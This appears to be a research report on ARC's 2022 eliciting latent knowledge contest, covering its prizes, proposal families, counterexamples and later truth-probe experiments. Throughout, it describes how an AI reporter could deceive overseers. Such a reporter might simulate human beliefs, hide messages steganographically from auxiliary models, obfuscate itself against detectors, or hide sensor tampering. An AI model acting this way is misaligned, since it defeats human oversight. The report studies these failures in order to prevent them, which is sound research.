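# What entrants to the 2022 eliciting latent knowledge contest did afterwards

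## The problem and the 2022 contest

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A model may represent facts that its human trainers cannot check, and the problem is to train it to answer questions about those facts honestly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded after leading language-model alignment work at OpenAI, posed ELK in a long report in December 2021. In January and February 2022, ARC ran a contest, open to anyone, that paid prizes for proposals. (ARC has no connection with the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks.) It is harder to establish what became of the proposals and the people who wrote them than to count the prize money, and the answer depends a good deal on what ARC had asked for.

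### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem using an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. Humans cannot operate the actuators well, so an AI system does. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera would show afterwards. Humans judge some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to copy their judgments, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

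This setup is weak because humans judge only how the future looks. Some action sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal. Others swap it for a convincing fake or tamper with the camera, and produce the same video. People who see only the video rate both outcomes alike, so the search doesn't favor plans that avoid tampering. Adding cameras helps only until some plan makes the diamond look safe on all of them at once. But for the predictor to get the video right, its computation must somewhere represent that the camera would stop showing the real room. This information is the latent knowledge. If people could get it by asking "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", they could reject the bad plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

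The designers ask such questions through a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers in ordinary language. The obvious first approach is to train the reporter on scenes simple enough that humans are sure what happened, and hope that it still answers correctly in scenes that humans cannot follow.

Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator reads the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms. For instance, if the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and answers "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The human simulator ignores nearly all of that internal state. It uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and answers with that conclusion.

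Training cannot distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. For a scene $x$ and a question $q$, the direct translator computes $T(z(x), q)$ from the predictor's internal state $z(x)$, and the human simulator computes $H(v(x), q)$ from the video and actions $v(x)$. The training label is the human rater's answer, which is $H(v(x), q)$ by construction. The designers chose training scenes in which the rater is right, so $T = H$ on all of them and both reporters get the same loss (the error score that training reduces). Their answers differ only in scenes where the rater would be fooled, and the training set contains none. If raters mislabel some training scenes, the labels favor the human simulator, because it reproduces the raters' mistakes while the direct translator is penalized for answering correctly.

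The same difficulty arises outside the vault example. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a language model that trainers reward for true answers. If one answer on the trainers' list of true answers is false and the model can tell, the rule "say what the questioner believes" fits the list better than "tell the truth".

### Ontology mismatch

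The natural response is to look for labels that would expose the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues tried several versions of this idea, and every contest entry had to start from the point where they got stuck.

Suppose a human operator runs the vault and tries to fool a human observer. The operator knows what happened, so the operator's labels would penalise a reporter that simulates the observer. But training could then produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough human, one who checks for every trick a person could think of. Such a reporter would still miss a trick that rests on physics no human knows. AI assistants might teach people that physics, but gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by many small corrections, may acquire knowledge with less computation than any process of inquiry humans can follow. ARC wanted a solution that needed only slightly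 more computation than training the predictor alone, so the humans might reach that limit before they caught up. People could instead skip the inquiry and adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. But that model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and then nobody could use it to label anything except the video itself.

This last obstacle is ontology mismatch, in which the model and the human describe the world in different concepts and no one knows how to translate between them. The standard example is a human who thinks in terms of solid objects and an AI that thinks in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues found this example useful but did not expect it to occur in practice. They worried far more about messy mismatches, in which the model's inner workings do not break down into anything a person would recognise as a concept. To keep the analysis tractable,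 they treated both the predictor and the human as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with probabilistic links between them. The direct translator is the correct mapping from the predictor's net to the human's.

### How ARC judged a strategy

ARC's method was a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker then describes a possible scenario, including how the predictor and the human reason in it, and identifies a bad reporter that the strategy would produce there. The builder may argue that the scenario contradicts itself or that training would favour the honest reporter. If the argument fails, the builder needs a new strategy.

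In one round from the report, the proposal is a penalty on complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the direct translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor's state, so the penalty should favour the direct translator. The breaker responds by enlarging the predictor. The human simulator stays the same size, but translation gets more complicated with each layer of abstraction between the predictor's concepts and the human ones, with no obvious upper limit. Eventually the penalty favours the human simulator.

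A counterexample had to be clear-cut. The breaker had to argue that the model understood the question, that its answer was plainly wrong about something concrete, and that it knew the correct answer. The usual evidence for such knowledge is that the model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place. The scenario did not have to be likely, because Christiano and colleagues wanted strategies that work in the worst case. They feared that a method good enough for human-level AI would fail soon afterwards, with little time to find another. They also argued that researchers can examine many strategies on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

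Under this standard, an entry's failure on paper is weak evidence about how it would perform on real models. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that many people who are hopeful about alignment expect honest answers to generalise without much trouble, in which case the mismatch would never matter in practice. So an entry that ARC could break might still have been worth testing, and its author might have had good reason to continue with it. ARC was also unsure whether a worst-case solution existed. Christiano put the chance at perhaps 50%, and the chance of progress within a year that would change the outlook at 25%.

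### The terms of the contest

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered prizes that entrants could win without solving ELK. Any strategy that handled all the counterexamples published so far, so that the breaker would need to add something new to the scenario, would earn $5,000. A proposal would earn $50,000 if ARC had not already considered it and it either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. Amounts in between were for promising ideas that ARC had thought of before, and for entries that contributed a new counterexample or clarified some part of the problem.

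The published counterexamples came as a list of unfavourable conditions, and an entry had to work with all of them holding at once or show that some of them could not hold. Among them were these:

- Translation between the two Bayes nets can be arbitrarily complex and can take arbitrarily much computation.
- The predictor's net is enormous but has a short description, in the way that a few physical laws can generate a vast simulation.
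- Simulating the human is cheap.
- The predictor can sometimes work out what the human will believe before it works out what is true.
- After tampering, it may be that no further action would reveal that anything is wrong.

ARC also told entrants that it doubted better data alone could solve the problem and that it was most interested in training objectives that depend on a model's internal structure. Once ARC had posted a counterexample in the comments, later entries also had to address it, so equally good entries could get different results depending on when they were submitted.

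ARC originally planned to evaluate entries until the end of January and perhaps stop sooner. In the forum thread under the announcement, *prizes for elk proposals*, a reader quoted this plan and complained that the chance of an early finish made it riskier to spend time on an entry. ARC later moved the closing date to 15 February.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that a major purpose of the contest was "to provide support for people understanding the problem well enough to start contributing", and that it was not trying to reward only ideas that were new to it. *ARC's first technical report*, the post that introduced the ELK report, had expressed a similar hope that readers would learn enough to do the research themselves. A prize could therefore mean that ARC saw a future in an idea, but it could equally mean that the entrant had learned enough to work on the problem. If the aim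 was to bring in contributors, an entrant who dropped the submitted strategy and went on to study honesty in models by some other route is a success for the contest.

### What ARC paid out

Along with the contest, ARC announced retroactive prizes for four earlier proposals: $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. In the comments on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Dalrymple estimated that he would have been about half as likely to come up with his idea if he had not read an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested that ARC give Viteri a quarter of the prize, and believed that it had.

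The first round covered entries received before 14 January. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

| Recipient | First-round award |
|---|---|
| Sam Marks | $20,000 |
| Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | $10,000 |
| "P", who asked to remain anonymous | $10,000 |
| Scott Viteri | $10,000 |
| Jacob Hilton | $10,000 |
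| Jacob Hilton and Holly Mandel, jointly | $5,000 |
| Maria Shakhova | $5,000 |

The amounts add up to $70,000. ARC wrote that the money went to eight people, but its list, counting P, contains only seven. Holden Karnofsky may be the eighth, though this is a guess. ARC judged his proposals worth $15,000 but could not pay him because he sat on its board. Karnofsky estimated his effort at 20 to 30 hours. He said he had reached his goal of understanding the ELK report well enough to criticise it, but had found no solution that excited him.

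For the whole contest ARC reported 197 proposals, 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, a total of $274,000. Take away the $24,000 for honorable mentions and $250,000 remains for 32 prizes, a mean of about $7,800. The retroactive prizes seem to be separate, since amounts of $3,000 and $2,000 fit neither class of award; they would bring the total to $285,000. These totals count awards, and some people had a share in more than one, so they do not give the number of winners. (Finding all the names is a task in itself.)

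No award reached $50,000, and the mean was much closer to the bottom of the scale than the top. ARC said that several submissions contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, but that most explored approaches it had also considered. It had underestimated how much entrants would converge on the same families of strategy. ARC also admitted to making fuzzy judgment calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and it warned against reading much into the lack of a prize, so the size of an award is a poor guide to which ideas deserved more work.

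The contest had at least some immediate effect in drawing people in. One recipient, who had been on the forum for about a month, wrote under the announcement that the award made them want to try harder at ELK. A commenter on the first-round results reported pursuing many ideas that led nowhere, but also grasping a few basics of modern machine learning. Remarks made in the week of a prize announcement are weak evidence of what people will be doing two years later.

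### A yardstick for later work

ARC set no test for what entrants should do after the contest. The test below was written for this report, and ARC and the entrants might well have chosen different criteria.

Later work counts as the same strategy if it develops the entrant's submitted idea for training a direct translator, in theory or by experiment. It counts as the same question by another method if it addresses how to find out what a model knows when humans cannot check, but does not develop the submitted idea. All other work, including other work on AI safety, counts as another subject. A submitted strategy counts as a sustained research line if at least two later works, published at least a year apart, develop it. The gap is required because a post from the spring of 2022 may be just a public write-up of the contest entry.

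The boundary of the first category is unclear for two reasons. Entrants converged on similar ideas and, as Dalrymple's case shows, borrowed from one another, so a later paper may continue a strategy that several people had submitted. ARC also did not publish all the entries, so some later papers have nothing to be compared with. When an entry's content is unknown, we can tell only whether the entrant kept working on the question. An entrant who proposed a penalty on the reporter's complexity and later trained probes, small classifiers that read a property such as truth off a model's internal activations, would be working on the same question by another method, however many papers resulted.

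## The winning strategies and the attempts to extend them

ARC announced the results on 9 March 2022. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorts the entries into families by the counterexample that defeats them, and the families cover about 90% of the submissions. For most strategies this summary is the main public record. Six of the families come with names attached:

| Family of strategies | People or teams listed |
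|---|---|
| Reward a reporter that is useful to another AI | 16 |
| Penalize a reporter that depends on too much of the predictor | 6 |
| Train a sequence of reporters | 3 |
| Compress the predictor's state | 2 |
| Require the reporter to be continuous | 1 |
| Use the reporter to define causal interventions | 1 |

The list is incomplete. It has 29 listings against 32 prizes, and two of the 29 are for Holden Karnofsky, who was not eligible for a prize. Scott Viteri and Holly Mandel, who both won money in the first round, are missing. ARC said in the comments that it had been inconsistent about listing people more than once. Still, more than half of the listings fall into one family, which fits ARC's remark about how much the entries converged.

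The best guide to what came afterwards is the index of ELK posts on the forum LessWrong, which runs to April 2026 and gives dates and comment counts. It doesn't name an author for some posts, and it would miss a draft that circulated only as a document.

### A reporter that is useful to another AI

The human simulator gives the same answers whenever two scenes produce the same video, so some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. But a reporter can use that state as a random seed to pick one of the worlds a human would think compatible with the video, then describe that world. Its answers then vary a great deal but still reflect only what a human would find believable. ARC had published this counterexample before the contest, so the best entries of this kind got only an honorable mention.

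The version that won prizes rewards variation only when a second model, the auxiliary AI, can use it. The designers train the auxiliary AI to perform a task with the reporter's answers, and the reporter scores well when the auxiliary AI does. In the most common form, the task is to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers that its internal units take on a given input. Other entrants had the auxiliary AI predict future observations, tamper with sensors, or defend them. Random answers should help little if the auxiliary AI has limited computing power. An answer derived from a seed carries information about the seed, but recovering the activations from it may be too hard.

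This is easy to break with steganography, which hides a message inside innocent-looking text. The reporter can pass data along by varying its phrasing without changing the meaning. It can also use questions on which the human has no firm view, since no training label will contradict its answer.

Suppose there are four such yes/no questions, and the true answer to each is "yes" with probability 0.11, independently of the others. The entropy of one honest answer, which is the average information it carries, is

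$$H(0.11) = -0.11\log_2 0.11 - 0.89\log_2 0.89 \approx 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5 \text{ bits}.$$

Four honest answers therefore carry about 2 bits. If the reporter and the auxiliary AI treat the answers as an arbitrary code, each of the $2^4 = 16$ possible patterns can stand for a different message, so the same four answers can carry up to 4 bits. A reward for information favors the code unless every true answer is as unpredictable as a coin flip, in which case the two tie. ARC thought channels like this are essentially always available, and gave only honorable mentions to entries that such channels could break.

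Entrants commonly proposed two repairs. One was to strip out everything except meaning, or to ask only questions with few possible answers. The other was to require the answers to be consistent with one another. Suppose the four questions overlap, so that only 6 of the 16 patterns of answers make sense together. The code can then carry at most $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits. Honest answers have to satisfy the same constraint, so they can't carry more than that either, and the code can still convey at least as much information as they do. But the code may now take far more computation than telling the truth, because for each message the reporter has to find a coherent story about the world that encodes it.

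ARC's harder counterexample assumes a world in which such stories are easy to find. Some facts have almost no connection to anything else the human asks about, so a reporter could give any answer about the dark side of the moon, for instance, without contradicting itself. Designers can avoid plainly irrelevant questions, but tampering gives the reporter the same freedom on relevant ones. Once a human suspects that someone has hacked the camera, many accounts of the room fit the video, and even the answer to "was there tampering?" becomes a bit that the reporter can use to encode its message. ARC considered the ease of finding such stories a substantive extra assumption, and gave prizes to the entries that could be broken only by making it.

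A few entrants then argued their case in public. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar published a prize-winning entry, *ELK contest submission* (2022), on 14 March. In their design the reporter is a bottleneck, because the predictor has to forecast the video by asking the reporter questions. Both are trained together on the accuracy of the forecast, while a set of human-written answers keeps the reporter's language natural. A reporter that simulated a human would pass on only what a human would conclude, so the forecasts would be worse in scenes that take superhuman understanding. They recognized that the reporter might pass hidden information through the bottleneck, or that the predictor might ask it what the input was. To counter this, they proposed penalizing long or high-entropy answers, as well as questions and answers that do not look human.

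In the example above, an entropy penalty could remove the advantage of the 4-bit code if the designers know roughly how much entropy true answers have. The reporter could still use its remaining 2 bits for whatever helps the forecast most. When a reader asked how the proposal would deal with steganography, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar replied that the penalty handles the simple kind but the general case remains open. The LessWrong index shows two comments on the post, this question and its answer. The post made a contest entry public and stated a limit, but did not develop the strategy further.

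Hoagy Cunningham went further in *ELK Sub—Note-taking in internal rollouts* (2022), posted on the day of the results. His system has no separate reporter. While it simulates the consequences of a plan, it must regularly convert its internal state into notes that humans understand, and back again. Before the notes are converted back, a model called the "Synonymizer" rewrites any text, image or video in them, changing the form but keeping the meaning, which should destroy messages hidden in the phrasing.

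To answer ARC's harder counterexample, Cunningham proposed training several systems from different starting points and having one continue from another's notes. Each system would presumably develop its own private code, so another system could understand only the part of a note written in plain human terms. He granted that the systems would eventually converge on a shared code. He also raised the objection that some plans may have no description in human terms at all. To address this, he proposed giving the system a few spare bits with no assigned meaning, which it would presumably use for the most important things it could not otherwise express, and concentrating interpretability research on those bits.

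This counts as an extension because the exchange of notes went beyond Cunningham's original entry. The main weakness, which he pointed out himself, is that the detour through human concepts may lose so much detail that the system performs poorly whenever it takes the detour. Its behavior then would not show how it behaves at full strength. The index records no comments on the post. Cunningham followed it on 30 April 2022 with *Note-Taking without Hidden Messages*, which drew two comments. The two posts are 52 days apart, far short of the year required for a sustained research line.

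The most searching exchange took place in the comments on the results themselves. One entrant argued that ARC had no counterexample to a proposal that ran the usual training in reverse. Instead of learning to go from the predictor's state $z$ to an answer $A$, the model learns to generate the state from a question $Q$ and its answer. Bayes' rule then turns this around:

$$P(A \mid Q, z) \propto P(A \mid Q)\, P(z \mid Q, A),$$

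and the system reports the answer with the highest score. A penalty on complexity is supposed to favor honesty. Given "there is a diamond on the pedestal", the simplest generator writes the predictor's representation of a diamond into the state. A generator that follows human belief would also have to work out every deceptive scene in which a human would say the same thing, and since the training labels are always right, the extra work gains it nothing.

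The Alignment Research Center (ARC) based its first rebuttal on a different submission by the same person. Once this was clear, ARC agreed that the proposal looked, at least for the moment, more promising than the versions that steganography defeats. It then sketched a possible counterexample in which the generator fills in the state piece by piece, starting as if there were no hidden tampering, and stops relying on the human's answer once the pieces already in place show that there was some. ARC admitted that this was not yet a formal description and that the proposal was somewhat harder to break than a related one in its own report. The entrant replied that this behavior would make a generator neither more accurate nor simpler, but later withdrew the reply. Another reader worried that a real deployment would produce states to which the learned distribution gives almost no probability, so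 the system would reject nearly everything it was meant to explain. Neither point is settled in the thread, and no title in the index indicates a sequel.

### A continuous reporter

Sam Marks is the only person listed for the second strategy, so it was presumably the proposal that won his first-round award. In ARC's illustration, a robber blocks the camera with a screen that shows a film of the undisturbed room. Putting up the screen takes one second on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The tenth takes about two milliseconds and is assumed here to be the first quick enough to fit between two camera frames.

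Hardly anything about the room differs between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers for both. The human simulator says that the diamond is gone for nine attempts and then abruptly says that it is there. Such jumps might give it away. For pairs of predictor states $z$ and $z'$ that lie close together, the designers could add a penalty such as

$$|R(z, q) - R(z', q)| \quad \text{whenever } \lVert z - z' \rVert < \varepsilon,$$

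where $R$ is the reporter and $q$ is a question, such as the position of an object, whose answer ought to change smoothly with the world.

The penalty measures closeness in the predictor's activations when it should measure closeness in the world. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a predictor that stores its picture of the world as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the list but greatly changes what it describes. For this predictor, the direct translator's answers must constantly change sharply in response to small changes in the activations, and a human simulator may well be smoother.

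ARC doubted that there is, in general, a smoother representation for the predictor to learn, such as one in which the observations, or the way the world changes over time, depend continuously on the state. It also pointed out that the physical world has jumps of its own, since a small change in a ball's momentum can abruptly change its position a few seconds later. ARC had neither seen nor found a definition of continuity that reliably favors the direct translator.

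That leaves a fairly specific open problem that a sequel could have taken up. The index lists one later post under Marks's name, *If you're very optimistic about ELK then you should be optimistic about outer alignment*, dated 27 April 2022, whose title concerns what an ELK solution would be good for. No title in the index is about continuity. ARC also noted that the intuition predates the contest, citing earlier work by Taylor and others, so a later paper on smooth reporters would not necessarily derive from this entry.

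### A sequence of reporters

Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and the team of Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas proposed approaching the alien predictor gradually. The designers train predictors $M_1, M_2, \dots, M_N$, each a little more powerful than the last, and a matching series of reporters $R_1, R_2, \dots, R_N$. The training pushes each change from $R_k$ to $R_{k+1}$ to be simple, instead of pushing the final reporter $R_N$ to be simple.

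To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a human simulator has a complexity of 50 units, that there are 100 steps, and that keeping a direct translator up to date adds 5 units per step. The final translator has a complexity of about 500 units, so a penalty on $R_N$ alone would select the human simulator. A penalty on each change would favor the translator at every step, because updating it adds 5 units while switching to the simulator adds 50. For the weakest predictor, direct translation may well be the simplest way to answer questions, so the chain has a good chance of starting honestly. The Alignment Research Center connected the idea to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest, because preserving honesty takes smaller updates than abandoning it.

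The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of predicting. ARC illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, in which some patterns, called gliders, travel across the board. One predictor could simulate every cell, and another could keep track of gliders. There may be no natural halfway point between these methods, but a predictor can still move smoothly from one to the other by running both and averaging the results, giving the new method a very low weight at first. The translator can't be added gradually in this way, because it needs a complete translation for the new method as soon as that method contributes at all. If that translation takes 80 units in the example and a human simulator takes 50, adding the simulator is the smaller change, and the reporter becomes a mixture, honest or not depending on which method the predictor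 used.

A defender could hope that intermediate predictors mix the two methods, simulating some regions cell by cell and others by gliders, and translate between them internally. The reporter could then reuse that translation. ARC answered that the breaker may also assume that the predictor gains more by improving the new method than by learning to translate. The rules of the game allow this, but it adds another pessimistic assumption to a case that already had several. The argument does not show how often real networks add whole new methods in this way, which is an empirical question.

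In the comments, one reader proposed reversing the chain. The designers would train a map from the activations of $M_N$ to those of $M_{N-1}$, then from $M_{N-1}$ to $M_{N-2}$, and so on down, instead of training every reporter on human answers. Each activation of the weaker model would be treated as a question for the stronger one to answer, and only $M_1$ would need a reporter that answers humans. Some map in the chain might still learn to simulate the weaker model instead of translating, but the reader thought this less likely, because $M_{N-1}$ is nearly as complicated as $M_N$ and so would not be easy to simulate. The reader also described a possible failure, in which extra complexity does almost nothing for many steps and then suddenly becomes useful, making it easier to simulate an earlier model than to translate. Nobody replied in the thread. Shiller's own post in the index, *Two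 Challenges for ELK*, dates from 21 February 2022, before the results.

### Fewer activations, compression and causal interventions

Six people, including Jacob Hilton and Maria Shakhova, are listed under a strategy that limits how much of the predictor the reporter may read. A human simulator needs the observations, while a direct translator needs intermediate results from earlier in the predictor's computation. The designers could penalize the reporter for each activation it reads, or penalize it if another model can reconstruct the observations from the same activations. But if the reporter can choose which activations to read for each input, then on some inputs it will need fewer to predict what the human will believe than to determine what is true. Choosing the activations in advance fails when the predictor keeps a running list of claims, because a given fact could then appear anywhere.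 Using random subsets fails when human simulation needs fewer activations than translation, because nearly every subset that allows translation will also allow simulation. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that the first objection has the same structure as one in its original report. This made it doubtful whether the entries had earned a prize, but most of them had other components that took more work to break.

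Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately the anonymous "P", proposed compression. Another model compresses the predictor's state into a short summary $Z$ that contains enough information to answer a large set of questions $S$ but too little to reconstruct the observations. In ARC's counterexample, the compressor first simulates the human, works out how probable the human would find each possible set of answers to $S$, and gives the shortest codes to the likeliest sets. This summary is shorter than an honest one because it omits everything that means nothing to the human. ARC was noticeably less sure of this counterexample than of its others. The naive version has to go through every possible world, and ARC wrote that it was unclear whether the counterexample is computationally feasible. It expected that a real compressor would translate in some places and imitate a human in others.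 ARC's objection seems to have damaged this idea less than its objections damaged the other prize-winning ideas, but no title in the index mentions a further attempt at it.

Abram Demski's proposal tests the reporter by changing the predictor. Suppose the reporter says the diamond is in the vault. The designers look for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter say the diamond is gone, recompute everything that depends on the changed part, and ask the reporter further questions, such as whether the pedestal is empty. A human judges whether the new answers are consistent. They should be if the reporter was reading the predictor's own record of the diamond. ARC's main counterexample is a reporter that checks one fixed spot in the computation. If the spot looks normal, the reporter simulates the human. If the spot has changed, the reporter reads the change as a coded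 instruction ("pretend the diamond is gone") and simulates a human who believes that. Writing the code takes a smaller change than altering the predictor's record of the diamond, so the search selects the coded instruction.

At least one person other than its author later wrote about this family. Demski posted *ELK Computational Complexity: Three Levels of Difficulty* on 30 March 2022. On 19 July, Rubi J. Hudson published *Abram Demski's ELK thoughts and proposal—distillation*, which received eight comments, and a post on the bounded complexity of solving ELK. The index lists nothing after July 2022 whose title refers to the proposal.

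ARC describes one more family of strategies without naming any winner. The predictor may hand part of its work to another AI that reasons in human concepts, so it has to translate its state into those concepts and back. Honest translation would save the predictor computation, but describing only what a human would believe would not, because the predictor would already have done the human's reasoning itself. The counterexample is a predictor that invents a situation to get the other AI to do its calculations. It describes a room where a computer in the corner is running a calculation the predictor needs, and adds that everything depends on the output. The other AI then works on that calculation, and the description has almost nothing to do with the real room. No later title in the index refers to this family either.

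### The dispute over obfuscation

The sharpest public disagreement was over a group of entries that won only honorable mentions. These entries were based on the idea that a human simulator contains a model of human reasoning, so it should be easy to adapt for predicting human behavior in general. The designers could train another model to predict that behavior from the reporter's activations, or measure how much they must change the reporter before it predicts people well. They would then reject any reporter that made prediction too easy.

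ARC replied that training could produce an obfuscated human simulator, one so scrambled that nobody can reuse its parts. Its extreme example was indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that hides everything about a program except its inputs and outputs. ARC argued that if human simulation is much simpler than direct translation, even a scrambled simulator is simpler than the translator, so training will favor it. It added that much weaker scrambling would be enough to defeat these entries.

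One commenter thought this far-fetched and cited figures. As of 2017, obfuscating a function that only checks whether 32 inputs are all true took 23.5 minutes and 11.6 gigabytes. An obfuscated version of a standard encryption function would take up 18 petabytes and take about 272 years to evaluate once. Another published method would take around $10^{27}$ years on an ordinary processor to obfuscate a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers.

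The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replied that obfuscation adds only a constant factor of overhead, while the breaker can make the gap in complexity between the human simulator and the direct translator large enough to outweigh any constant. ARC also argued, less formally, that people can already tell little about what a network is doing from its weights, and that a network that training had specifically pushed to be incomprehensible could be much harder to understand.

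The commenter accepted that this was good enough for a contest about conceivable failures, but still expected the interpreter to succeed in practice. Activations look meaningless to people, but training has shaped them so that the rest of the network can use them, and a second network should be able to learn to read them too. ARC agreed that gradient descent could probably learn to use an obfuscated reporter's activations. Its remaining objection was that these entries work only if getting from a reporter to its obfuscated version is simpler than getting from a direct translator to a human simulator, which nobody had shown.

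The commenter's figures do little to weaken ARC's argument, because they concern the strongest kind of obfuscation and ARC needed only a weak kind. But the argument doesn't establish that ordinary training would produce a scrambled simulator, and it was not meant to. Finding out would require training reporters and examining them. One recipient of an honorable mention sketched how this might work. A detector tries to predict the activations of a purpose-built human simulator from the reporter's activations, and the reporter is trained to defeat the detector. The entrant thought that a reporter could more easily hide a simulator in its weights than run one on real inputs without leaving traces. The entrant admitted to not having fully checked the sketch against the known counterexamples and asked for feedback, but the thread shows no reply.

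### When the proposals stopped

Readers of the results also asked ARC whether the work was making progress. Mark Xu, a co-author of the ELK report, answered that ARC had spent about nine months on the problem, had mostly ruled out solving it with a simple trick, and had not yet found anything like a core obstruction. He put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three. He wrote that ARC would not relax the problem until a counterexample seemed to show a fundamental reason why the original was impossible. One commenter called this a mistake, arguing that data alone never determines a single model, so any solution must assume something about a model's structure. Requiring a solution to work for every conceivable model, the commenter argued, rules out the most promising approaches.

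Another entrant reached a similar conclusion after proposing to train many reporters, feed them strange inputs, and look for the minority that behave differently, on the theory that direct translators are rare. ARC replied that there are exponentially many ways to modify a human simulator so that it behaves oddly on strange inputs, and that each is more likely to arise than a direct translator, so the honest reporters would not stand out. The entrant agreed, called the approach an interesting dead end, and decided that a solution would need prior assumptions about the model's architecture or statistics. This gave at least some entrants a reason to leave the worst-case game, even if they remained interested in the question.

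New proposals kept appearing for a while. The index lists *Vaniver's ELK Submission* on 28 March 2022, *ELK Proposal—Make the Reporter care about the Predictor's beliefs* on 11 June and *Representational Tethers* on 16 September. None of them drew any comments, while the contest announcement drew 152 and the results 50. Readers were still interested in the subject, though. The index lists seven posts from December 2022 to March 2023 about *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, a paper on finding what a model knows by experiment, and two of them drew more points than the contest results.

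## Sam Marks's later experiments on what models know

Sam Marks won $20,000 in the first round, more than anyone else, for proposing that a reporter should be continuous. From 2023 on he published a series of experiments on how to find out what a language model knows, and he was still adding to it in 2026. None of the experiments seems to develop his prize-winning idea.

Marks does not appear to have published his entry, so the best account of it is the one in ARC's results. The Alignment Research Center explained the appeal of the idea by observing that a human simulator works backwards. The world produces a video, and the simulator goes from the video to the world that a human would infer. A continuous function can have an inverse that jumps. For example, let $t$ run from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and send it to the point

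$$f(t) = (\cos 2\pi t, \sin 2\pi t)$$

on a circle. Nearby values of $t$ land on nearby points, and each point comes from exactly one $t$. But the points for $t = 0.01$ and $t = 0.99$ are also close together, on either side of $(1, 0)$, so anyone working back from the circle to $t$ meets a jump there. The videos of the ninth and tenth robberies of the vault are neighbors of this kind.

Seven weeks after the results, Marks published a short post about how useful an ELK solution would be. He reasoned that an AI that predicts the world well enough presumably contains a model of what humans value. People who could elicit that model could turn it into a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) and train an agent to maximize it. Marks credited these ideas to ARC's report. He also thought it rather crazy to expect elicitation to work for something as vague as human values, and pointed out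 that ARC was asking only for honest answers to narrow questions, such as whether anyone had tampered with a sensor. A reader objected that an agent trained on a correct reward may still learn to pursue something else, and Marks replied that he hadn't fully appreciated this.

### A direction for truth

Marks's first experiments on what models know date from October 2023. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wanted techniques to determine whether a model believes a given statement, and they cited the ELK report for this aim. They worked with LLaMA-2 language models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

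Other researchers had already trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true, and critics had found that some of these probes failed on statements containing the word "not". Such a probe may have learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in its training data, which is a small version of the problem with the human simulator.

Marks and Tegmark therefore built datasets in which such a feature would differ from truth. Each dataset follows one template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" or "x is larger than y". Other datasets negate these statements, reverse the comparison, or join two statements with "and" or "or". For a harder test, they added three collections of more varied claims from earlier papers, the largest with 31,960 statements.

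A probe meant to detect truth could be detecting plausibility instead, because a language model learns which words are likely to come next. For the plain city statements, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that the 70B model gives the text. For the negated ones the correlation is −0.63, since the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark also made a control set of 10,000 nonfactual texts that end in either the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) or the 100th most likely. A probe trained on this set learns only plausibility.

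Marks and Tegmark first had to find where in the model to take their readings. They gave it a prompt with two labeled examples and a false third statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and recorded the relative probabilities it gave "TRUE" and "FALSE" as the next word. Then they ran the prompt again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", saved the activations, and copied them one position and one layer at a time into the run with the false statement. The copies that shifted the probabilities fell into three groups: one at the city's name, one at the end of the statement and its final punctuation, and one just before the answer. They took their readings from the second group, where the model seems to store a summary of the whole statement.

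When they plotted these activations along the two directions of greatest variation, true and false statements separated clearly in the two larger models. The direction of separation sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13B model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, while in the 70B model they separated in the same direction. The smaller model may represent something like close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, and a plain statement linking them is true while a negated one is false. If this is right, training a probe on both plain and negated statements should cancel out the association and leave truth, and probes trained on such pairs did generalize better.

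The probes themselves are simple. If $\mu^+$ is the average activation over true statements and $\mu^-$ the average over false ones, the probe that Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean uses the difference between them:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They preferred this to logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, because logistic regression can tilt away from the direction it is supposed to find.

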